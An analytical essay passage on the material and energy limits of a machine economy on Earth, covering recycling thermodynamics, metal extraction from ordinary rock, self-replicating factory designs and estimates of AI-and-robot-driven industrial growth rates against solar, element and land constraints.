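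A companion paper, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, suggests that a civilisation approaching the limits of its planet might expand beyond it simply to have more room to shed heat. Shulman puts the energy and cooling capacity of the rest of the solar system at about 2 billion times Earth's. He expects that a rich society could move its computing into orbit and leave the oceans as they are, since data centres don't need to be near their users. But the machines would have to start moving early. If the economy doubled every year and was still entirely on Earth when its heat first caused 1 K of warming, the warming would reach the 6 K threshold in less than three years.

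## Calculations of how completely materials can be recycled

A machine economy that stayed within the Earth's heat budget would still lose some of its material every year. Moving parts rub together and shed particles too fine to collect, and rain washes rust off exposed iron. Mixing causes losses too. Shredding a car leaves bits of copper wiring among the steel. Steelmakers remove many impurities by blowing oxygen through the molten metal, but the oxygen burns iron before it burns copper. The copper therefore builds up each time the steel is recycled, and too much of it makes the steel crack during hot rolling.

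None of this destroys atoms. *The Isotopic Limit of Recycling* (2024), a thought experiment that starts from particle physics, finds that the current limits to recycling are not physical. But recovering scattered atoms takes energy and equipment.

### The dispute over complete recycling

In the 1970s, the Romanian-born economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen began to argue for a "fourth law of thermodynamics". In its simplest form, according to a Kyoto University thesis by his former student Kozo Mayumi, the law says that complete recycling is impossible in a closed system. A closed system exchanges energy but not matter with its surroundings, which is very nearly true of the Earth. Georgescu-Roegen pointed to friction, cracking, clogged pipes and metal fatigue, which scatter matter until nobody can use it. If he was right, a machine civilisation confined to the Earth would eventually run out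 of usable materials, however much sunlight it captured.

Mayumi shows that this "law" doesn't fit the rest of thermodynamics. Textbooks describe an ideal engine that exchanges only heat with its surroundings and can repeat the same cycle for as long as the heat flows. The Earth resembles such an engine, running between the hot Sun and cold space. Disorder in matter and disorder in heat are both entropy, so a flow of energy can carry both away. When a gas expands to N times its volume, its entropy rises by R ln N per mole, where R is the gas constant. A piston can compress the gas back to its original volume and entropy. The piston's work leaves the gas as heat, which the planet can radiate to space.

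In *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth* (1999), the physicist Robert Ayres also argued that the second law of thermodynamics permits total recycling if the system has an outside source of exergy (energy that can do work) and a large stockpile of inactive material.

A simple model shows what the stockpile does. Suppose machines with a total mass M scatter a share a of their material each year, and recovery plants extract a share b of the waste heap W. The heap stops growing when

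aM = bW, so that W = (a/b)M.

If the machines lose 1 percent of their mass to the waste heap each year and the recycling plants recover 0.1 percent of the heap, the heap levels off at ten times the mass of the machines. Recycling is then complete and the machines need no new ore, even though the plants miss 99.9 percent of the waste in any one year. Machines would start with a large heap left by people. Halloy and colleagues estimate that people released about a trillion tonnes of solid, liquid and gaseous waste between 1900 and 2015, roughly the mass of today's technosphere.

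The recovery plants would wear out as well, but this would support Georgescu-Roegen's objection only if a plant lost at least as much material as it recovered. Suppose that recovering a kilogram of metal scatters 50 grams of the plant. Recovering those 50 grams scatters another 2.5 grams, and the whole series adds up to about 53 grams.

Bianciardi, Tiezzi and Ulgiati (1996) subtitled their paper *The 'recycle of matter' debate* "physical principles versus practical impossibility". Ayres later cited their 1993 paper on complete recycling to support the view that nothing in physics rules it out, given enough exergy. Some ecological economists still hold the older view that it is impossible. *Thermodynamic Roots of Economics*, from CASSE, a group that campaigns for an economy that doesn't grow, maintains that the second law rules out perfect recycling.

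Ayres and Bianciardi's group are right that physics allows complete recycling, but Georgescu-Roegen was more accurate about how hard it is in practice. He noted that chemists can describe an ideal device for unmixing gases, but nobody has thought of one that would work for liquids or solids in general. Each mixture needs its own procedure, often with many steps. Mayumi rejects Georgescu-Roegen's "fourth law", which says complete recycling is impossible, but still concludes that no real economy could meet the conditions for it.

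### The minimum work of unmixing

The example of the gas and the piston also tells us how much work separation must take. If a substance makes up a fraction x of the atoms in a mixture, it is as thinly spread as a gas that has expanded 1/x times. Gathering one mole of it therefore takes at least

W = RT ln(1/x),

where T is the temperature in kelvins. According to Gutowski, this minimum equals the work that was lost when the materials mixed. The formula applies when a plant removes a little of the substance from a very large body. Separating the mixture completely takes slightly more,

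W = RT [ln(1/x) + ((1 − x)/x) ln(1/(1 − x))],

but the extra term is never larger than RT. Valero (2006) proposes using minimum work of this kind to value minerals, by asking what it would take to make them again from common materials.

Average rock in the Earth's crust contains about 60 parts per million of copper by weight, or roughly one atom in 50,000. At room temperature RT is 2.48 kilojoules per mole, and the natural logarithm of 50,000 is 10.8. Multiplying the two gives the minimum energy needed to separate copper from the rock, 27 kilojoules per mole. This is about 0.4 megajoules per kilogram of copper, only about enough to bring a litre of water to the boil.

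The minimum energy also rises very slowly as a metal becomes more dilute. Palacios, Abadias Llamas and colleagues point out in *Producing metals from common rock* that it tends to infinity as the ore grade tends to zero, but spreading copper a thousand times more thinly would add less than 0.3 megajoules per kilogram.

The formula leaves out the work of finding things. Suppose a million screws have fallen off machines, and each could be in any of a trillion places. Their scattering adds so little entropy that reversing it would take, in principle, about a ten-trillionth of a joule. In practice, someone would have to travel around to find and collect them, which would take far more energy. Mayumi makes the same point about Georgescu-Roegen's favourite example, a broken string of pearls, whose disorder is hardly entropy in the physical sense. Better sensors and cheap robots could reduce search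 costs enormously without approaching a physical limit.

### Copper from ordinary rock

Real mines use far more energy than the minimum, even though they start with much richer rock. Ayres (2005), in *On the Practical Limits to Substitution*, reports that the copper ore being mined worldwide averaged 0.9 percent copper and took 50 to 100 megajoules per kilogram of pure metal. More efficient operations use less. A review of 400 mine sites, reported in *Mining legacy processes setting the industry behind in sustainability targets*, found an average of about 25 megajoules per kilogram, and Ayres puts the best smelting and refining at about 10.

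Grinding accounts for about 40 percent of the energy used at those mine sites. This is 10 megajoules per kilogram of copper, or 25 times the theoretical minimum for extracting copper from ordinary rock. Rosa and Rosa explain that crushing is entirely irreversible. Most of a mill's energy goes into heating and breaking rock that contains no copper, and none of that work can be recovered.

The energy needed to handle rock rises in proportion to the quantity of rock, not to its logarithm. A kilogram of copper takes about 110 kilograms of ore at 0.9 percent, and nearly 17 tonnes of average rock. Copper is also harder to release from average rock. In ore, it forms grains of its own mineral, which can be separated from the rest after grinding. In average rock, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, so a plant has to break down the crystals chemically. Ayres calls this the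 "mineralogical barrier" and expects it to multiply the energy needed by hundreds or thousands. For lead, he gives 400,000 megajoules per kilogram, compared with about 10 from today's ore. *The energy needed to concentrate minerals from common rocks* (Palacios, Abadias Llamas and colleagues, 2019) modelled the concentration of copper from average rock with current technology and found that it would take ten times as much energy as an earlier, more theoretical estimate.

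A civilisation that captured much more sunlight than people do could have enough energy to extract these metals from common rock, although Ayres concludes that even the most optimistic view of future energy supplies rules this out. The world mines about 23 million tonnes of copper a year. If every kilogram took 100,000 megajoules, a thousand times Ayres's upper figure for today, the total would be about 73 terawatts. That is almost four times humanity's present energy use, but less than a thousandth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Released as waste heat, it would warm the planet by about 0.04 K. The machines would have to process some 380 billion tonnes of rock a year, roughly ten times as much material as industry moves now. That rock would also contain far more iron and aluminium than today's industry uses, so the energy and processing could be spread across several products.

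Nobody would need to start mining ordinary rock soon. Arndt and Philibert (2025) expect copper reserves and resources to sustain present growth with only a small fall in ore grade, and think innovation will probably stop the energy used per tonne from rising. Their forecast concerns the energy transition, so it is little guide to the next thousand years. But a machine civilisation could mine its own dumps before granite, because a scrap heap with 1 percent copper is as rich as a good mine and its contents are already above ground.

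### Why bulk metals are near the floor

Making a material takes more than separation. Most metals occur as compounds with oxygen or sulphur, and breaking those bonds also requires a minimum amount of energy. One study compares this thermodynamic minimum with the embodied energy of 123 materials (the energy that industry uses to make a kilogram from raw resources). Most of the minimums are between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram.

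| Material | Embodied energy now (MJ/kg) | Thermodynamic floor (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 13 | 7 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Silicon for power electronics | 66 | 8 |
| Porcelain | 11 | 0.02 |
| Copper | 37 | Below zero |

The embodied energy figures count electricity as the fuel a power station would burn to generate it, which exaggerates the gap for aluminium. The best iron and aluminium plants use up to about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. A machine civilisation could not make new steel or aluminium with much less than half the energy that the best plants use today, however intelligent its designers were.

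The theoretical minimum energy needed to extract copper from its ore is below zero because most of the ore is a sulphide, which releases more energy when its sulphur reacts with oxygen than it takes to free the metal. The ore is in effect partly a fuel, which smelters burn using oxygen that photosynthesis put in the air. Almost all the energy used to produce copper therefore goes into handling rock and into inefficiencies in the process. That leaves more room for improvement, but producers still have to move the rock. Old copper has no sulphide to burn, so once it has corroded to oxide, turning a kilogram back into metal takes at least 2 megajoules.

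Recovering metals therefore takes much less energy before they corrode or mix. Melting clean aluminium scrap takes about 1 megajoule per kilogram in theory, compared with 29 for making the metal from its ore. Similarly, cutting the copper wiring out of a car before shredding takes very little energy, whereas steelworks have no cheap way to remove copper from molten steel.

### How losses compound

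Small losses matter because machines lose material every time they are rebuilt. If a share r of the material survives each cycle, then after n cycles the share left is rⁿ, and half is gone when

n = ln 2 / ln(1/r).

If 95 percent of a material is recovered in each cycle, half the stock is gone after 13 or 14 cycles. An atom is used 1/(1 − r) times on average before it is lost, where r is the fraction recovered, so at this rate it is used 20 times. The length of each cycle depends on how long the machines last.

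| Recovery per cycle | Cycles until half is lost | If machines last 1 year | If machines last 20 years | Average uses per atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 7 years | 130 years | 10 |
| 95% | 13.5 | 14 years | 270 years | 20 |
| 99% | 69 | 69 years | 1,400 years | 100 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 690 years | 14,000 years | 1,000 |

Making machines last 20 times longer reduces the need for replacement material as much as cutting recycling losses from 5 percent to about a quarter of a percent. The world's vehicles, vessels and machinery weigh up to 20 billion tonnes. At 95 percent recovery, maintaining that stock would take about a billion tonnes of replacement material a year if everything lasted one year, but only 50 million if it lasted twenty. A recovery rate of 95 percent is well above current practice. The European Union recycles only about 24 percent of its metals, according to figures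 reported by Halloy and colleagues.

Over geological time, no plausible recovery rate would be enough by itself. Machines that lasted 20 years and lost only one part in a million at each rebuilding would still have lost half their original material after 14 million years. The lost material would still be on Earth, mostly in the waste heap, and the half-life shows how long a civilisation could wait before it had to mine it.

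Fast growth makes recycling less useful, because today's scrap comes from machines built when the economy was smaller. If production doubles in the time that a machine lasts, perfect recycling can supply only half of the material for new machines. If production doubled every year and machines lasted twenty years, scrap would supply about a millionth of the material. Scrap could therefore supply more of the material for an industrial explosion if machines were short-lived, but their owners would have to recycle far more carefully once growth stopped.

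Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues (2026), in *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints*, argue that used materials can be purified, but that above a certain throughput industry dilutes them faster than it can recover them on sunlight alone. They conclude that society has to use materials more slowly and design technology that works more like living things. This describes present industry well, since industry recovers little of what it uses. The argument is less convincing as a limit on machines, because they don't calculate the throughput at which recovery would fall behind. The copper example suggests that sunlight could power a good deal of recovery even from ordinary rock, although the equipment would be a much bigger undertaking.

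### How living things reuse their elements

Halloy and colleagues' earlier figures allow a rough estimate of how often life reuses its materials. Photosynthesis and respiration cycle about 10⁷ kilograms of carbon a second, while volcanoes supply about 10⁴. If the volcanic supply roughly replaces the carbon that sinks into rock, a carbon atom passes through living things about 1,000 times before it is lost. Microbes take between 1,000 and 10,000 kilograms of nitrogen a second from the air and volcanoes add about 10, which gives 100 to 1,000 uses. Phosphorus cycles at about 10⁴ kilograms a second and sediments take about 10³, so each atom is used only about ten times. The figures are given only as powers of ten, so any of these ratios could be wrong by a factor of several.

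In the table's terms, life recovers about 99.9 percent of its carbon in each cycle but only 90 percent of its phosphorus. It has still lasted for billions of years because the movement of the Earth's crust lifts old sediments back to the surface, where rain dissolves them. The biosphere therefore works as Ayres describes, with sunlight, a huge inactive stockpile and slow recovery from it, partly through geological processes.

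Carbon and nitrogen are easy to reuse because both spend time as gases. Wind carries carbon dioxide to every leaf, so nobody has to collect it. But carbon dioxide is so dilute in air that the formula gives a minimum of 1.6 megajoules to extract each kilogram of carbon, four times the minimum for copper from rock. Plants manage this with thin leaves that have a large total surface, and they don't have to crush anything. Phosphorus has no common gaseous form, and Ayres notes that fertiliser phosphate soon forms insoluble compounds in soil, which plants can't easily use.

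Carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen make up about 95 percent of the mass of living things, which need metals such as copper and zinc only in trace amounts. Fungi and bacteria break down dead organisms because they get energy from doing so. Scrap metal doesn't supply energy for its own recycling in this way, because it releases energy by corroding, which makes it harder to reuse. Industry also uses up to 80 of the 92 natural elements, and a single steel alloy can contain 20. The silicon in a chip must contain less than one part per billion of impurities before a factory deliberately adds others.

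Ayres makes one exception to his case for unlimited recycling. He argues, wrongly, that nothing can replace fossil hydrocarbons as a source of carbon for chemicals, because no known process except photosynthesis turns carbon dioxide into hydrocarbons or pure carbon. The Sabatier reaction, known for more than a century, makes methane from carbon dioxide and hydrogen, and the related Bosch reaction makes solid carbon. Both take energy, but machines could use them to recycle the carbon in plastics and carbon fibre through carbon dioxide in the air, as plants do with the carbon in wood.

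They could also rely on common elements, as life does. Twelve elements, including iron, aluminium, magnesium and silicon, make up more than 99 percent of the crust by Ayres's figures. Machines built mainly from these would not need to recycle them well, because almost any rock would provide more. Aluminium wire can already replace copper in power lines. It needs a cross-section about 60 percent larger but weighs only half as much.

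Electronics would be harder to build this way, though they contain only small amounts of most scarce metals. At 100,000 megajoules per kilogram, extracting a gram of metal from ordinary rock would take as much energy as three litres of petrol contain. A metal ten times rarer than copper might take ten times as much. A civilisation could supply that much energy for the small amount of metal in a processor, but not for the much larger amount in a power line.

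## Design studies and economic models of self-copying industry

Recycling can supply metal for a stock of machines, but something has to build the machines first and replace the factories that make them. In 1980, a NASA study team designed a factory that could copy itself. More recently, researchers have used economic statistics to estimate how fast existing industry could copy itself if robots did all the work.

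### NASA's lunar factory

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the NASA design. A 100-tonne "seed" would land on the Moon and, using only local resources and established ways of processing them, grow into a factory that could make useful products and complete copies of itself.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace the idea to a 1979 workshop that considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. A 100-tonne factory would take 6,000 years if it made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it first multiplied by copying itself. The longer time implies that 100 tonnes of machinery makes about 170 tonnes of goods a year. Making a million tonnes in one year would therefore take about 6,000 factories, which is between twelve and thirteen doublings of the first one. The 20-year limit would allow about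 a year and a half for each doubling.

Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, said in a speech that the technology already existed and that engineers could complete the development in about a decade. But the factory's four designers had only part of a summer to work on it, and the report's *Feasibility* section calls the job "tremendously complicated and difficult". NASA's next leaders chose not to fund it, so nobody has tested the growth estimate.

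### Why the last few percent are hardest

Closure is the share of parts, materials and energy that a self-copying industrial system can supply for itself. It depends on what the system starts with. As an extreme case, the NASA team imagined a robot that only had to insert a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot. The first robot would produce a working copy, but its closure would be close to zero.

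Suppose a factory can make a share c of the mass of each copy and has to import the rest. Each tonne of imports then supports

1/(1 − c)

tonnes of new factory. That is 10 tonnes at 90 percent closure and 100 tonnes at 99 percent. Imports go much further as closure rises, but they still have to grow as fast as the factories do. If the supply of imports stays fixed, the factories stop doubling and grow by the same amount each year. If imports stop, so does the copying. For machines on Earth, the imports would come from industry that people run, so 99 percent closure would leave them almost as dependent on people as 90 percent.

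The NASA team aimed for complete closure and thought it achievable. It argued that closure was plausible for materials, but only if the factory used few elements. Extracting all 84 elements that industry commonly uses would stretch the copying time to between 100 and 1,000 years, because the machines would have to process enormous amounts of soil to collect the rarest ones. Closure was harder to assess for parts, because a rigorous proof would have required a list of every screw, spring and gear in the seed. The team never had a full list and offered a plausibility argument instead.

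Frames, pipes and panels make up most of a factory's mass, and a few machines can make them from a few materials. A processor weighs only grams, but making one takes extremely pure silicon, many special chemicals, precise optics and very clean rooms. The equipment for this has its own parts, including more processors. Similarly, the machines that grind precision bearings need precision bearings themselves. Making the last 1 percent of the factory's mass could take more kinds of equipment than making the first 90 percent, and the factory would have to copy all of that equipment.

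The team's development plan left making these parts until last. In the first stage, a robot would assemble another robot from ready-made circuit cards and joints. In the second, it would start from individual chips, motors and bearings. In the third, it would build the machines that make such parts.

A later lunar design, *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), starts with incomplete closure. Operators would land as little as 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years and control it remotely at first. The system would take over more of its own production until it needed nothing from Earth, and would end with 156 tonnes of equipment, including 60 humanoid robots. Those masses imply an average closure of at least 92 percent. But the estimate comes from simple modelling, and like the NASA figures it doesn't show that a small lunar factory could make chips.

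### Three stages of an industrial explosion

The world economy already has complete closure in one sense, since it imports nothing from other planets, but it includes human workers and the farms that feed them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, considers how fast production could grow as AI and robots took over the workers' jobs.

In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them in real time and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that individual workers could become about twice as productive and firms three times as well run. Office workers moving into manual jobs might double output again, bringing the total gain to roughly tenfold. The economy would then depend on human manual labour even more than it does now.

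In the second stage, robots replace those workers. A network of factories would make machines that make the parts for more factories, though no single robot would copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things. Davidson and Hadshar expect small machines to copy themselves faster than large ones, just as bacteria reproduce faster than animals.

They estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value went into new factories, the stock would double in about two years. Robot labour would add some costs, but robots could work day and night, and better management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

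The second estimate starts with the value of a single robot's work. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that worked around the clock at the standard of the best workers might do six times as much, worth $240,000 a year. At $100,000 each, robots could pay for their own construction in five months. But today's price includes only a small yearly share of the cost of the factory that builds the robot, and rapid growth would require new factories immediately. Including that cost raises the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing human designers and managers with cheap AI lowers it to about one year.

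Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note. They give a doubling time of about a year in the main text, but are less confident in the appendix, which concludes with "a few years". Both methods use prices, which would change a great deal in an economy without wages.

They expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make, with the number of robots doubling between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. They base an upper limit on the growth rate on animals. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Extending industrial learning curves gives even shorter doubling times, less than a second in the most aggressive version. No factory could work that fast, so the curves must stop holding before that point.

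Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that the Earth could support 100 trillion robots if each used 100 watts and 5 percent of sunlight went to powering them. At 60 kilograms each, the robots would weigh 6 trillion tonnes, six times as much as the present technosphere. Together they would use 10,000 terawatts, the lower end of Shulman's budget for the whole planet.

### Growth rates from input–output tables

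Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, has since calculated the growth rate industry by industry in a series of essays. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) summarises the results. The calculation assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, including controlling robots, at a competitive cost, but otherwise uses existing technology.

It relies on input–output tables, which the US government compiles by surveying businesses about what they buy and from whom. The tables have a row and a column for each of about 400 industries and show, for example, how much electricity aluminium smelters use and how much aluminium aircraft factories buy. Other tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

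An economy with only one product shows how these figures determine growth. Suppose that production uses up a share a of the output, and that replacing worn-out equipment takes a share d. If the economy needs k units of equipment for each unit it makes in a year, it can grow at most at the rate

g = (1 − a − d)/k.

If production uses 40 percent of output, wear takes another 10 percent, and the equipment is worth half a year's output, the continuous growth rate g is 1.0 a year. At that rate, the economy doubles about every eight months.

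The full calculation replaces a, d and k with tables A, D and K, and output with a list x that has an entry for each industry:

(I − A − D)x = gKx.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves the list x unchanged. Solving the equation gives the fastest growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it, a method that goes back to von Neumann. Binder adds robots and computing as industries, and neither slows growth much. A $30,000 robot that replaced labour worth $30 an hour and worked continuously would pay for itself in six weeks.

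A robot economy could double roughly every year. Growth is much slower today because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would also be pointless without workers to run them. If a robot economy reinvested only half its output, it would still double every 20 months.

Growth would be slower at first because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

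*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* allows producers to change their methods. Robots don't need offices or driver's cabs, and cheap robot labour would make some old methods attractive again, such as those of a 1947 steel mill that used more workers and less machinery. These changes raise Binder's central estimate of the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

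Building delays become more important as growth speeds up. If new equipment takes a time L to start working, and the economy would otherwise grow at a rate r, its actual growth rate satisfies

g = r e^(−gL).

With a half-year delay, an economy that would otherwise grow at 1.0 a year grows at only 0.7. Making its equipment ten times as productive raises that rate from 0.7 to about 2.7, less than a fourfold increase. A reader's comment on the essay suggests building everything smaller, since many industrial processes finish five times sooner at a fifth of the size. The commenter estimated a doubling time of about five weeks, but noted that ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule.

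### Energy payback as a limit

A power system must produce enough energy to replace itself before it can support growth. The time this takes is its energy payback time. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. An economy running entirely on such panels could grow no faster than 10% per day, even if energy were the only constraint.

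Binder calculates the equivalent time for other industries, meaning how long an industry's equipment takes to make enough of its own product to replace itself, including what its suppliers use. The figures below assume that factories run as intensively as they could in an emergency, without the equipment that serves only human workers.

| Industry | Payback with present energy sources | Payback with solar electricity |
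|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Maximum growth of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

The whole economy grows more slowly than any single industry could, because each industry also needs the others' products. With present energy sources, the maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year, doubling the economy every seven months. Switching to solar electricity lowers the rate to 0.48, or a doubling every 17 months. Electricity is then by far the tightest constraint, because panels, cables and batteries take so much energy to make. If energy were free, the first rate would rise only to about 1.5 a year, and machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

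Fossil fuels therefore allow faster growth for a while. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy is several times larger, and damage to the climate would limit the use of coal and gas long before supplies did.

### A solar grid built to last one year

Today's solar panels are heavy because owners want them to last 25 years outdoors. Binder designed a system meant to last only one year. Its panels are plastic films weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines would unroll over the ground and fasten with steel staples. Two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, would turn about a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. Aluminium cables would carry the power, and batteries that work by rusting iron and reversing the rusting would store it overnight.

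At a sunny site, each square metre would deliver an average of 40 watts. A grid with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission would take 0.90 megajoules to build for each watt it supplied. It would earn that back in

900,000 joules ÷ 1 watt = 900,000 seconds, or about 10.4 days.

The panels account for less than a fifth of the energy, and most of the rest goes into cables, pylons and power converters. With today's materials, the payback time is 10.4 days, and using the power near the panels would cut it to 4.3. If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy to make, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4.

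Building the factories that make the panels also takes energy, and in a fast-growing economy the factories are always new. An aluminium smelting cell uses as much energy in about 16 days of running as it took to build. A plant that makes power chips takes 151 days to reach that point. Binder includes 36 such processes and the construction time of each plant, and finds that the grid could double every 16 days. Other versions of the calculation give doubling times of 9 to 23 days. With today's kind of factory instead of purpose-built ones, doubling would take about a month.

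Some of this technology exists only in laboratories. Researchers have run one of the battery's catalysts for hundreds of hours, but the design needs it to last a year. Manufacturers do not yet make the double-layered panels on a large scale. The system would still quickly recover the energy used to build it if these parts took several times as much energy to make as Binder estimates. It is much less certain whether an entire economy could double as quickly as its power supply.

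### Running short of elements, then of land

Binder estimates how much of each element the grid would contain at different sizes. The largest size, 6,000 terawatts, is what the panels would generate if they covered all the land on Earth. The table below is in millions of tonnes. Reserves are deposits that miners could extract profitably today, and resources also include deposits that might become profitable later.

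| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | 0.19 or less | – |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | – |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |
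| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 |
| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | at least 7,500,000 |

Caesium and iodine reserves would run out first, at 60 to 70 terawatts, less than four times the power people use now. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and a different light-absorbing layer could probably avoid the need for caesium. Tin and nickel reserves would run out at around 500 terawatts.

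The table suggests that copper would become a problem before panels covered most of the land, whereas Binder writes that this would happen only afterwards. The listed copper resources would run out at about 1,700 terawatts, with panels on less than 30 percent of the land. Estimates that include undiscovered deposits reach 5 or 6 billion tonnes, about enough for full coverage. Machines could also replace much of the copper with aluminium, so the shortage would probably change the design before it stopped construction.

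Land is harder to replace. An 18-terawatt solar grid would occupy 450,000 square kilometres, or 0.3 percent of the world's land. After eight more doublings it would cover more than three-quarters. Full coverage would take about 12 years at the 17-month doubling time of an economy that runs on today's solar technology, or four and a half months if the doubling time were 16 days. Seven-eighths of the land would still be free three doublings before full coverage, so people watching the panels spread might not see how close the limit was.

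Solar panels would take the sunlight from forests, grasslands and farms well before waste heat reached the thresholds in Balbi and Lingam's calculation. Even if all the land were bright, reflective ground, covering it with panels would add only about 9,000 terawatts of heat, less than the 10,400 that would warm the Earth by 6 K. Allowing for feedbacks lowers that threshold to 3,800 terawatts, but panels would have to cover two-fifths of the land to reach it.

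A civilisation that ran on reactors would meet the two limits in the reverse order, heat before land. Fission or fusion plants could supply thousands of terawatts from a small area, so the Earth would overheat while most of its forests still stood. Binder rejects fission and fusion for rapid growth because large power stations take too long to build. The fastest route to a large machine economy therefore also takes the most land from living things.

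A machine civilisation could leave much of the land alone and reach its energy limit only slightly sooner. If it confined its solar panels to the driest fifth of the land, it could still generate 1,200 terawatts, more than 60 times what people use today. Using the other four-fifths would allow only 2.3 more doublings, or a little over two years of growth for an economy that doubled annually. Panels at sea would also postpone the limit, though they would shade the plankton beneath them. Generating the 10,000 terawatts that Davidson and Hadshar allow for robots would take 250 million square kilometres of Binder's panels, about half the planet's surface, land and sea combined.

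### Fast growth against recycling

Short-lived equipment suits a growing economy. If output doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years will spend almost its whole life in an economy far larger than the one that built it. *Part 3* estimates that the economy would grow more than a billionfold over those 30 years. The machine's makers would have done better to build a cheaper, shorter-lived one and use the savings for more factories.

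If a grid takes about 10 days to generate the energy needed to build it, replacing it every year would use about 3 percent of its output. A conventional panel that takes a year to generate the energy needed to build it, and lasts 25 years, uses 4 percent.

The problem is the supply of materials. A grid covering all the land would contain 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, and machines would have to rebuild the whole grid every year. If they recovered 95 percent of the copper each time, they would lose about 260 million tonnes a year, 11 times what the world's mines now produce. They would have to recover 99.6 percent to keep losses down to current mine output. They would also have to recycle carbon, because the plastic films would otherwise use up the world's fossil fuel reserves in about 45 years.

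If the grid doubled every 16 days, it would cover the land before any of its panels were a year old, so there would be no scrap to recycle and no reason to have built recycling plants. Half the panels would later wear out within the same 16 days, because machines would have built half the grid in the final doubling. The factories could replace them quickly enough, but would need new ore or a new recycling industry to supply the materials.

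Freitas and Merkle describe a similar change in living populations. When space and food are plentiful, selection favours organisms that reproduce quickly and invest little in each offspring. As a population fills its surroundings, selection shifts towards fewer, fitter offspring and more efficient use of resources. They use the standard logistic equation for such a population:

dN/dt = RN(1 − N/C),

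where N is the number of machines, R their unrestricted growth rate and C the number that the environment can support. Growth slows smoothly to zero as N approaches C.

A lack of room may slow self-copying machines even earlier. Freitas and Merkle note that if factories spread outwards over a surface and each stays where it was built, those in the middle soon have no room for copies. Only the factories at the edge can still multiply, and growth becomes quadratic, like the area of a spreading stain. Starting from many separate places postpones this slowdown. In Binder's model, transport also postpones it by carrying materials and power to wherever there is room, but this requires longer cables and adds delay.

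A machine economy could plan the change from disposable to durable equipment, but it would have to begin before growth ended. It would then grow more slowly while its competitors were still expanding. This would be easier under single control than in an economy made up of rival firms or states.

### Chips, transport and regulation

The most common objection to Binder's growth rates concerns computer chips, which were also the hardest part of NASA's factory. A reader of the series argued that doubling the production of advanced chips every year might be very hard with present technology, because the supply chain is complex and slow. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs, and that producers could compensate for long delays by expanding earlier. But Binder admitted to not having studied the matter in detail, and said that the tables might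 hide a chip bottleneck inside a larger industry.

The tables can't settle this dispute. They record computing in dollars, which is why its payback time appears to be only ten days. A dollar's worth of chip-making equipment counts the same whether it is a common pump or a lens that only one firm can polish. The calculation also ignores trade, so it treats machines that the United States imports as if domestic factories could make them in the usual way. Older kinds of chip would be easier to produce in quantity, but robots running on them might be slower or use more power. Binder concedes that robots and silicon chips are harder to analyse from first principles than power and metals, and could slow growth more.

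Transport is a problem mainly for the fastest estimates. The 16-day doubling time assumes that consecutive factories stand next to each other. Binder found that the doubling time would stay below about a month even if materials lost up to 12 days at each link in the chain. That result assumes a far busier transport fleet than today's. Binder's vehicles take 38 days to handle goods with as much embodied energy as the vehicles themselves, while today's trucking industry takes 732. Robot drivers could keep lorries moving day and night, but they would not prevent queues at ports or let ships cross oceans much faster.

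Some tasks might resist automation. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. By then, engineers would probably have automated the rest. This is a good reply about growth, but a machine economy that was 95 percent automated could not survive without people, because it would stop if they stopped doing the other 5 percent of the work.

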